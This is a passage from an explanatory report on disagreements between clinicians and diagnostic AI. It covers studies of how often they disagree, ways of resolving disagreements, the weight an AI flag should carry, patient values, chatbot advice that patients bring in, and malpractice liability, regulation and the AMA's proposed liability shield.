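The AI and the cardiologist agreed mostly about patients who seemed healthy. Among patients whose scans the AI could read, 151 were judged to have disease by the AI, the cardiologist or both. Both found disease in only 38 of these, the cardiologist alone in 77, and the AI alone in 36.

Disagreement was more common in patients who already had other risks. The percentages below cover the 625 patients for whom both gave a clear answer.

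| Condition | Disagreement in patients with it | Disagreement in patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Known coronary artery disease | 28% | 16% |
| Diabetes | 26% | 16% |
| High blood pressure | 22% | 14% |

Mahdavi and colleagues point out that the AI examined only images, while the cardiologists also knew the patient's history. That history may have helped them interpret an ambiguous scan, but it may also have made them too ready to see disease in a patient with diabetes. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether knowing the history made the cardiologists' readings better or worse.

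The researchers also asked 61 British cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted them. They most often said they would order more tests. Many would ask a colleague or review the patient's records and other results more widely, and a few would do nothing. On average, they wanted to be 69% confident before keeping a diagnosis of heart disease without further action, and 65% confident before keeping an all-clear.

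Taken literally, the second figure means a cardiologist could do nothing about a patient with a 35% chance of heart disease. Most cardiologists would probably not accept that risk if it were put to them that way. An all-clear should also require more confidence than a positive diagnosis, because a missed narrowing can cause a heart attack. The small difference in the other direction may be chance, but it suggests that cardiologists in such a survey are reporting a feeling of confidence rather than a calculated probability.

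Extra testing can be expensive. Britain performs about 61,000 of these scans a year, and Mahdavi and colleagues put the cost of an unnecessary investigation at about £2,300. Patients in whom the cardiologist found disease would probably have had more tests anyway, so the added cost comes mainly from patients whom only the AI flagged. They made up 4.2% of patients in the trial. If the national rate were the same, testing them all would mean about 2,600 more investigations a year, costing nearly £6 million.

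### Five ways to settle it

| What settles the disagreement | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The treating clinician decides | It is quick, and she knows the patient | She may keep her own mistake |
| The AI's answer stands | It is quick and consistent | The AI may lack a crucial fact |
| A second clinician reviews the case | Someone can question the first clinician's reasons | It takes time, and both clinicians may make the same mistake |
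| The clinician orders another test | It provides new information | It costs money and can cause delay, false alarms or injury |
| The patient chooses between explained options | The choice reflects what matters to the patient | The patient can't tell whose forecast is right |

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, discusses most of these and suggests combining them. For example, a hospital could automatically send high-risk disagreements to another clinician and leave the rest to the doctor in charge. She also proposes standing panels of doctors, data scientists, lawyers and ethicists. A panel would meet too late to help someone in an emergency department, but it could review a year's disagreements and change the rules for future patients.

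The choice should depend largely on how much time there is and how much harm could result. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old man whose symptoms could come from his heart or stomach. The doctor suspects the stomach and wants to send him home, while the AI reports a high probability of a heart problem and recommends admission. Suppose the doctor considers both opinions and puts the chance of a heart problem at 5%. She is still probably right about the stomach, but if she sent home 1,000 patients like him, about 50 would leave with an untreated heart problem. It is safer to keep him for a few hours for a blood test and a repeat heart tracing than to debate whose judgement is better.

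This works because the tests are cheap and waiting in hospital does little harm. The decision is harder when every option is dangerous, as when a patient with a possible clot has recently had a serious bleed.

### Is the AI a peer?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. On one common view, someone who learns that a peer disagrees should become less confident, because an outsider would think the two equally likely to have made the mistake. If an AI is a clinician's peer, then on this view she should become less confident when it disagrees with her.

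Clinicians disagree about whether an AI's opinion counts as a second opinion. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study of people who diagnose melanoma, some compared the AI's opinion to that of a more expert colleague, and others to that of a peer or a less expert colleague. A patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* thought only another doctor could give a second opinion. He saw the AI's advice as data, like a reading from a heart monitor.

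The patient may be right, but data can change a doctor's mind too. Suppose an AI for lung clots has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%, the averages in a review cited by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues. A flag is then about 6.3 times as likely in someone who has a clot as in someone who doesn't (88% against 14%). If the AI's errors are independent of the radiologist's, its flag should change her estimate as follows:

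| Her estimate before the flag | Her estimate after it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 30% | 73% |

A radiologist who was 95% sure there was no clot should now be only 75% sure. She can accept this without regarding the AI as a colleague, just as she would accept a blood test result. She only needs to know how often the AI is right about patients like this one. If the same blurred images tend to mislead both her and the AI, its flag should lower her confidence less.

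People often don't make this adjustment. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated their own judgement. But they also made less effort when the AI was confident, so telling everyone to trust the AI more could lead them to make less effort.

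A clinician can reasonably give the AI's disagreement little weight if she knows why it went wrong. For example, if it flagged a shadow that she recognises as a surgical clip, she can disregard the flag, because the clip explains it. A general feeling that she knows the patient better is a much weaker reason, since she would probably have the same feeling when she was wrong.

### Should disagreement always bring in a second doctor?

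Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement", under which another physician must give an opinion if a diagnostic AI contradicts the first physician's initial diagnosis. They think an AI can't replace that colleague, because two doctors can explain their reasons to each other and share responsibility for the decision. In a summary of the argument, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they note that a physician could get around the rule by looking at the AI's diagnosis first and fitting her own to it. They suggest software that responds only after she has given hers.

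How much work the rule adds depends on how often clinicians and the AI disagree. It would have required about 33 second opinions per 1,000 scans in the lung-clot study and about 132 per 1,000 patients in the cardiology study. In the cardiology study, the AI rejected the scans of 26% of patients, and the rule would not have been triggered for them because there was no AI opinion.

The benefit of asking a second clinician depends on how often she makes the same mistakes as the first. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the clinician was wrong in 90 of the 130 disagreements and the AI in 40. Suppose a second clinician repeats her colleague's mistake in half of the 90 cases and agrees with her colleague's correct answer in 36 of the 40. She then settles 81 disagreements correctly and 49 incorrectly. Adding the 60 cases that the first clinician and the AI both got wrong gives 109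 errors, which is far fewer than the first clinician's 150 but slightly more than the AI's 100.

Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, object that the rule requires the physician to justify her decision only when the AI disagrees. When it agrees, the matter seems settled. Yet both can be wrong, and the AI's agreement may make her more confident in a mistake. Jongsma and Sand argue that she needs good reasons whether or not the AI agrees.

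They are right that agreement doesn't prove anything, but a hospital with few doctors to spare still has good reason to treat agreements and disagreements differently. In the same example, a second doctor who reviewed the 130 disagreements would see 90 of the first clinician's errors. If she reviewed 130 randomly chosen agreements instead, she would see about 9. The treating doctor should have reasons for every decision, but most second opinions should go to the disagreements. Reviewing a small random sample of agreements would then show how many shared errors the rule was missing.

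### Against treating it as a contest

Jongsma and Sand later made a broader criticism with Giorgia Pozzi, a philosopher at Delft. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026), they reject any general rule that the clinician should defer to the AI, overrule it or ask a colleague. They argue that all three rules treat disagreement as a contest that one side must win. But each side may be partly right, and the disagreement may reveal an uncertainty that everyone had overlooked.

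They illustrate this with an imaginary 75-year-old who has a small lung clot, kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient without drugs, partly because the patient is stable and worried about bleeding. After seeing the AI's advice, the doctor might choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed. A second doctor might take too long to arrive, or recommend yet another treatment.

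Pozzi and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement:

- The evidence may differ. The AI has the scan, while the doctor can also see that the patient is comfortable.
- They may have the same evidence but weigh it differently, for example by giving more or less importance to a bleed five years ago.
- They may have different aims. Avoiding a fatal clot and avoiding a fatal bleed are both cautious, but they lead to opposite treatments.

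This is the most useful part of their argument, because it helps the doctor decide what to do next. If the AI lacked evidence, she can supply it and run the AI again. If the dispute is about how to weigh the evidence, she can look for data on similar patients, but more data won't settle a dispute about aims.

Their preference for a middle course is less convincing. A short course of treatment may be a sensible compromise, but it could also expose the patient to a risk of bleeding without preventing the next clot, so it needs its own evidence, just as the two original proposals do. A doctor and an AI can continue to disagree about what is best, but someone must decide whether to prescribe treatment before the patient leaves the hospital.

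Pozzi and colleagues also conclude that medicine shouldn't have one standard protocol for all disagreements. That is reasonable, but a hospital can still set a default for each common situation and let doctors depart from it. Without a default, the result of a disagreement depends on who is on duty. In the lung-clot study, one reader rejected half of the AI's alarms, while another accepted nearly all of them.

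### Facts, values and Mr Brandt

If an AI is usually right about clots, its opinion should carry weight on whether a patient has one, which is a question of fact. That record gives it no authority on whether he should accept a risk of bleeding to lower his risk of another clot, because that is partly a question of value. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) goes further, arguing that only a moral agent can determine what should be done and that an AI is not one. But the case for limiting the AI's role doesn't depend on whether a machine could be a moral agent, because even the doctor, who is one, has no special knowledge of how much a particular patient minds losing his independence.

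Suppose Mr Brandt is 82 and lives alone. A scan shows a swelling in the main artery of his abdomen that could burst. An AI recommends surgery, his surgeon advises against it, and Mr Brandt is afraid of ending up in a care home. The table gives the AI's and the surgeon's forecasts for 100 patients like him after two years. The numbers are invented.

| | Living independently | Needing daily care | Dead |
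|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, according to the AI | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Surgery, according to the surgeon | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| No surgery, according to both | 65 | 5 | 30 |

The surgeon and the AI disagree about one fact. The surgeon expects five more deaths after surgery than the AI does, because Mr Brandt walks slowly and has lost weight, and the AI's data included neither. But even on the surgeon's forecast, surgery gives Mr Brandt a better chance of being alive in two years. The surgeon advises against it because he thinks the extra survival isn't worth 15 more people in 100 needing daily care. The AI's developers designed it to maximise survival, so it gives no weight to that loss. Each recommendation therefore contains an assumption about what Mr Brandt wants.

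Let independent life count as 1, death as 0 and life with daily care as v, a number that only Mr Brandt can supply. If the AI's forecast is right, surgery is better for him when

60 + 20v > 65 + 5v,

which means v must be more than 1/3. If the surgeon's forecast is right, surgery is better when

55 + 20v > 65 + 5v,

and v must be more than 2/3.

If Mr Brandt thinks life with daily care would be barely worth living, he should decline surgery whichever forecast is right. If he thinks it would be almost as good as his present life, he should have the operation. The factual dispute affects the decision only if his v is between 1/3 and 2/3. So it makes sense to talk to him before spending days trying to settle the forecast.

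Few patients could put a number on v, but the surgeon can ask Mr Brandt what he would most hate to lose and which risk he would rather take. The surgeon should also find out what outcome Mr Brandt imagines. If Mr Brandt pictures a locked ward, but the likely result is a carer who helps him dress each morning, he may feel differently once he knows.

If Mr Brandt's answer puts him in the middle range, the surgeon should try to narrow the factual dispute. He could check how accurate the AI has been for frail patients and ask an anaesthetist to assess Mr Brandt's fitness. If the dispute remains, Mr Brandt should hear about it, because it could change his decision. But the surgeon shouldn't ask him to choose whether to believe the doctor or the machine. As Berz argues, patients can't reasonably arbitrate between two authorities they have no way to assess. The surgeon could instead tell him that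 between 75 and 80 of every 100 patients like him would be alive two years after surgery, explain why the estimates differ and say which he finds more convincing.

### When the patient brings the AI

Patients increasingly arrive with advice from their own AI. OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical man with diabetes whose chatbot has read his glucose monitor and suggests more insulin. His specialist advises against it because he has recently had episodes of dangerously low blood sugar that the monitor data didn't include. This is a dispute about evidence, and the specialist can end it by telling him which fact the chatbot lacked.

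Disagreements are harder to settle when the patient has consulted a chatbot himself, because the hospital did not choose it and usually has no record of its accuracy. The chatbot's answer also depends on what he typed, and he may have left out a drug or a symptom. He may also have asked more than one chatbot. If each of three had an independent 10% chance of wrongly telling him that his chest pain was harmless, there would be a 27% chance that at least one did, and he might believe that one.

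Xie and colleagues propose that clinics sort such advice by risk. A doctor can discuss a suggestion about sleep or exercise in the ordinary way. Advice about drugs, diagnoses or monitoring needs a closer check, and a warning of something like a heart attack or suicide needs an immediate response. For the riskier kinds, the doctor would record what the AI recommended, why she accepted, changed or rejected it, any preference of the patient's that affected the decision, and the final plan. (That record may also matter if someone later questions her decision in court.)

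They also want the doctor to find out which data the advice is based on and how old they are. A chatbot's conclusion that a patient's blood pressure has got worse might be based on recent readings from a reliable cuff or on a watch that estimates blood pressure poorly. If nobody can tell, the doctor should treat the advice as something the patient has reported and check it herself.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested these proposals in a clinic, but their advice on the conversation itself is easy to try. They suggest that the doctor talk about the evidence, the risks and what the patient wants, rather than argue about whether she or the AI is cleverer. She might start by asking what worried him enough to consult a chatbot. If he has kidney disease and the chatbot recommended frequent ibuprofen, for instance, she can explain that the drug may damage his kidneys further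 and offer another treatment for his pain. Telling him only to ignore the chatbot would leave him in pain, and he might take the ibuprofen anyway.

Patients who bring a detailed AI summary may also get more of the doctor's attention than equally sick patients who don't. Xie and colleagues suggest that clinics give every patient the same symptom form before the visit, offer help from staff or an interpreter to those who need it, and see the sickest patients first.

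## Who answers for harm after a disagreement?

A patient who comes to harm after a clinician and an AI disagree will usually have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, to get compensation. Suppose a man arrives at hospital with what looks like a stroke. Software flags bleeding on his brain scan, but the radiologist sees none and reports the scan as clear. Another doctor gives him a clot-dissolving drug, the bleeding gets worse and he suffers permanent brain damage. To win a case against the radiologist, he has to establish:

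- Duty. She owed him care because she had taken on the job of reading his scan. This is rarely in dispute.
- Breach. She fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances.
- Causation. Her mistake caused his injury. He has to show that this is more likely than not, so if the bleed would probably have done the same damage anyway, he loses even if she was careless.

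As Berz explains, English courts do not treat a doctor's wrong decision as a breach of duty if a responsible body of medical opinion supports it and that opinion is logical. They also weigh the risk and seriousness of harm against the burden of preventing it. In the earlier lung-clot example, a radiologist who put the chance of a clot at 5% before the AI's flag should have raised it to 25% afterwards. Three in four such flags would still be false alarms, but a second look takes a minute and a missed clot can kill. A court would find it easier to fault her for not looking again than for disagreeing with the AI.

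In the United States, lay jurors usually decide whether there was a breach, after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026).

If a clinician overrides an AI that was right, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the warning she rejected, but if she follows an AI that was wrong, the lawyer can argue that a competent doctor would have noticed the error. Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, warns in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that following AI advice that departs from standard care can put a doctor at legal risk. But he has seen almost no lawsuits involving AI, so most of the evidence on how juries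 might react comes from experiments.

### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists facing lawsuits, one who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed a lung cancer that later killed the patient. The researchers randomly varied whether the case involved an AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. These are some of the results for the brain bleed:

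| What participants heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Telling participants about the AI's errors made them more lenient. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI is never wrong.

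That explains the 33% less well than it explains leniency towards a radiologist who contradicted the AI. The participants behind the 33% were told the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong. If the rate was low, the all-clear may have looked dependable and the radiologist's agreement with it reasonable.

When the radiologist has rejected a flag, the useful figure is the share of flags that are false. The software in the earlier example raised 11 false flags for every true one. A radiologist who rejected every flag would therefore be right 11 times in 12, but a jury would hear only about a rejection that was wrong.

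A radiologist who uses AI can lose fewer cases overall, even with a higher chance of losing each one, because the AI prevents some of the injuries. Suppose she would miss 100 bleeds without AI and every one led to a trial. At the experiment's rates, she would lose 56. Now suppose an AI flags 60 of the 100 and she accepts 45 of those flags. She would still miss the 15 bleeds whose flags she rejected and the 40 that the AI missed too. She would lose about 11 trials over the first group and 20 over the second, or 31 in all. She would lose more trials with the AI than without it only if she rejected at least about 50 of the 60 correct flags.

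These percentages can't predict what real juries will do. The participants read a summary, while a real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates together. Most malpractice claims end before a jury decides them. The participants also knew that the patient had been bleeding, which makes the AI's warning look more obvious than it would have to the radiologist. The comparison between versions of the case is more reliable than any single percentage because every group faced the same artificial conditions.

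### Reading the scan twice

The same group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. They published the results in *Nature Health* in March 2026, and the figures here come from the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. In this version of the brain-bleed case, the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always missed the bleed. Half of the 282 participants heard that she had read the scan once, with the AI's answer in view. The others heard that she had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

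| | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| One reading | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| Two readings | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The difference is 22 percentage points, and chance alone would rarely produce one so large (p = 0.0002). With two readings, the result was close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment, so the extra reading seems to remove most of the penalty for disagreeing. The experiment can't show whether participants credited the radiologist for her extra effort or for forming her own opinion first.

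The patient suffered the same injury in both versions. In the heart-sound experiment, recording an answer before seeing the AI's did not make participants more accurate, so a second reading might protect the radiologist in court without doing much for her patients. It could also count against her if she correctly read the scan as a bleed and then changed her answer after the AI cleared it, because the record would show the change. Nobody has tested how jurors would react to that.

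### Following unusual advice

Bernstein's experiments concern missed diagnoses, while Tacconelli and colleagues studied treatment and included cases in which the doctor followed the AI and harmed the patient. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the patient came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

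| What the doctor gave | 1,202 US laypeople | 1,358 German laypeople | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The Americans rated doctors who followed the AI's advice 0.42 points higher, whichever dose it recommended, and doctors who gave the standard dose 0.29 points higher, whatever the AI had advised. They therefore rated a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice about the same as one who gave the standard dose against it. These laypeople's ratings gave little support to Anderson's warning, though it may still prove right in court. The German physicians, who stood in for court experts, were more lenient overall and rated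 doctors who accepted the AI's advice about equally whether or not the advised dose was standard.

The pattern for Americans matches that of an earlier experiment with the same story, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). But both experiments used a single invented case, and Tacconelli's participants answered in 2023 and 2024. Every average was above the middle of the scale, so it isn't clear that these differences would change a verdict.

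### What if the AI is better than the average doctor?

Berz, writing about English law in 2026, argues that overriding an AI is not negligent just because the AI performs better on average. If trials showed that an AI found more brain bleeds than the average radiologist, for example, a patient would still have to show that it was better than their own radiologist at judging their case. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may do worse than a specialist, or do badly on patients unlike those in its training data.

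On her account, a doctor has to take the AI's recommendation seriously only if three conditions hold. Regulators must have approved the tool, and the hospital must be using it for its intended purpose. A body such as NICE must have endorsed it. The doctor must also be able to find out, in clinical terms, why it made that recommendation.

If all three hold, a doctor who overrides the AI isn't automatically negligent, but she has to explain why. She might point to a feature of the patient that the AI wasn't designed for, evidence that it does badly on similar patients, or a test result that contradicts it. General unease or a few bad experiences with the tool would not be enough. She can also be negligent for following its advice. If software clears a scan but the patient's symptoms still suggest a brain tumour, she may need to order another test.

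The first two conditions are sensible, because an individual doctor can't validate an AI and a national body can. The third, which requires an explanation, is harder to defend. Doctors rely on many drugs and blood tests without being able to explain each result, and in Jabbour's experiment, showing clinicians what a biased AI had looked at did little to restore their accuracy. A good record on similar patients would usually be a better reason to trust an AI than a plausible explanation. Making explanation a legal condition could also excuse doctors who ignore a very accurate tool because nobody can explain how it works.

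Berz's more practical advice is that clinicians record the AI's output and how they weighed it against the other evidence. For the man with the brain bleed, the note might read: "AI flagged left frontal area. Looked again: old calcification, same on last year's scan." This takes ten seconds to write and gives a court the clinician's reason to assess. English judges may draw conclusions against a hospital that had a duty to keep such evidence and didn't.

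### What the rules require of the human

The European Union's AI Act classes most diagnostic software as high-risk. Developers have to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias and disregard or reverse an output. Hospitals have to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. They also have to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't require a clinician to approve every output, so it doesn't rule out AI working alone.

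These duties have not yet begun. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. If the AI flags a woman's cancer and the arbitrators dismiss it, she might not find out until her next screen, which in Britain is three years later. A hospital that kept its logs for only the minimum time would have deleted them by then.

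In the United States, the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an opinion article by an emergency physician who works for an AI company. Software falls outside the FDA's rules for medical devices if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. One example is a program that warns a doctor about a dangerous drug interaction before she signs a prescription. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) explains that software intended to diagnose or treat still comes under those rules. In November 2026 the FDA was considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework.

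Under the exemption, no regulator has tested the software, so the doctor is the main safeguard. If she doesn't check a recommendation, perhaps because the last two hundred were right, the patient may sue her for that failure. British rules on AI scribes also assume that clinicians will review the output.

American states decide who may practise medicine, which is why Utah had to waive its rules for the prescription pilots. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) describes several laws that states passed in 2026:

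- Eight states limited insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage on the word of an AI alone.
- At least five restricted AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed person to provide therapy.
- California required health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools.

The Trump administration has urged Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome. KFF thinks a broad override is now less likely, because Democrats will control Congress from January 2027.

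California's rule should make it harder for a hospital to punish a doctor for overriding an AI. But if she exercises independent judgement, it is also easier to argue that she is responsible for the decision and any harm it causes.

### The AMA's call for a shield

On 9 November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy to change this. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA will seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants protection for physicians who use a tool as intended when the tool injures a patient. The AMA wants hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product to answer for the product's errors, and it wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and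 disclose their products' limitations.

The best argument for the policy is that doctors often can't detect the fault. An AI might base a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results, or put an urgent patient at the back of the queue before any doctor knows about him. Contracts can make doctors' position worse. In an Alabama case over a death, the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Johns Hopkins researchers wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They think responsibility shifts unduly to doctors because people see doctors as controlling the technology.

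But there is a strong case against a broad shield. A doctor who overrides an AI for a good reason has not been negligent, so the law already protects her if the court gets the facts right. A shield for every override would also protect doctors who had no reason. In the ear study, junior residents were right in only 8 of 48 overrides. The other 40 may not have been negligent, but a blanket shield would stop patients from asking whether they were.

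Patients could also find it harder to get compensation. To win against a software company, they would often have to prove that the product was defective. Even a good AI makes mistakes, and Berz points out that an error doesn't by itself prove a fault. If an AI misses 5% of bleeds, as its maker disclosed, a patient whose bleed it misses may be unable to prove a defect. The AMA's proposal would shield the doctor as well but is less clear about who should pay, so that patient could end up with nothing.

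A narrower rule could address much of the bind. The law could protect a doctor who looked again and recorded a specific reason at the time, and judges could ensure that jurors hear how often the AI's alarms are false. Where AI systems are so opaque that patients routinely can't show who was at fault, Berz suggests considering a scheme that compensates them without proof of negligence. Someone would have to fund it, and hospitals and companies would still need an incentive to prevent injuries.

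*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) proposes treating the physician and the AI as a single responsible unit. This describes shared work well, but such a unit has no money to pay damages and no licence that could be revoked. A court would still have to divide the damages between the doctor, the hospital and the developer.

### How liability changes the work

The threat of a lawsuit can affect how clinicians use AI before any case reaches court. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of breast radiologists in which more than 52% named fear of lawsuits as a source of stress.

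Bernstein worries that doctors will order extra tests to protect themselves. A doctor doesn't pay for a follow-up scan but bears much of the legal risk of leaving it out, so she may order one even when she is almost sure that the AI is wrong. If doctors ordered a test after every disagreement with the software that produced 52 false flags for every patient the clinician had missed, they would run 53 tests to find one such patient. Some of the other 52 patients would be exposed to radiation needlessly or spend a week worrying.

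She might also give in when she shouldn't. Suppose a doctor would lose 73% of the cases in which she overrode a correct AI and 50% of those in which she followed a wrong one, and the harm is equally serious. (The second figure is borrowed from the case where both missed the bleed, so it is only a rough guide.) If r is the probability that the AI is wrong, overriding is the safer choice for her in court only when

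0.73(1 − r) < 0.50r,

which means r must be more than about 0.59. If she thinks there is a 55% chance that the AI is wrong, her patient is better off if she overrides it and she is safer if she doesn't. A pair can beat the AI only through correct overrides, so a legal penalty for overriding may remove part of the reason for having a clinician there.

Fear of lawsuits also discourages clinicians from recording disagreements. Some hospitals permanently store the AI's marks with the scan, where a lawyer can find them years later. A doctor who expects this may prefer software that keeps no record, or change her first answer before anyone sees it. The hospital then loses the override records it needs to find faults in the AI. Lawmakers could let hospitals study these disagreements for safety without making the studies evidence in court. Patients would still need access to their own records, or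 the protection would hide mistakes from the people they harmed.

Ordinary negligence law is hardest to apply when the responsible clinician never saw the patient. Under the AI strategy in Córdoba, a radiologist named as responsible for the unread exams would have missed 11 cancers without opening an image, so she could not have read those exams carelessly. Any carelessness would have been in choosing the software, setting the threshold or checking the results.

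A framework that the AMA released in October 2026 is more useful here than its call for a shield. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. It isn't binding, but applied to the problems in earlier sections, it might work like this:

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
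|---|---|
| A radiologist dismissed a flag without looking again | The radiologist |
| A hospital set the threshold so low that staff stopped reading the flags | The hospital |
| An update made the AI miss one kind of bleed, and the developer didn't warn anyone | The developer |
| The hospital received that warning and kept using the software | The hospital |
| An AI wrongly cleared a scan that no clinician was meant to read | Whoever approved the sorting rule, and the developer if it had overstated the AI's accuracy |

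A hospital that puts a doctor's name on work that AI did alone should let her see the software's error rates, change its threshold and switch it off. If she can do none of these, the hospital itself should answer for the harm.
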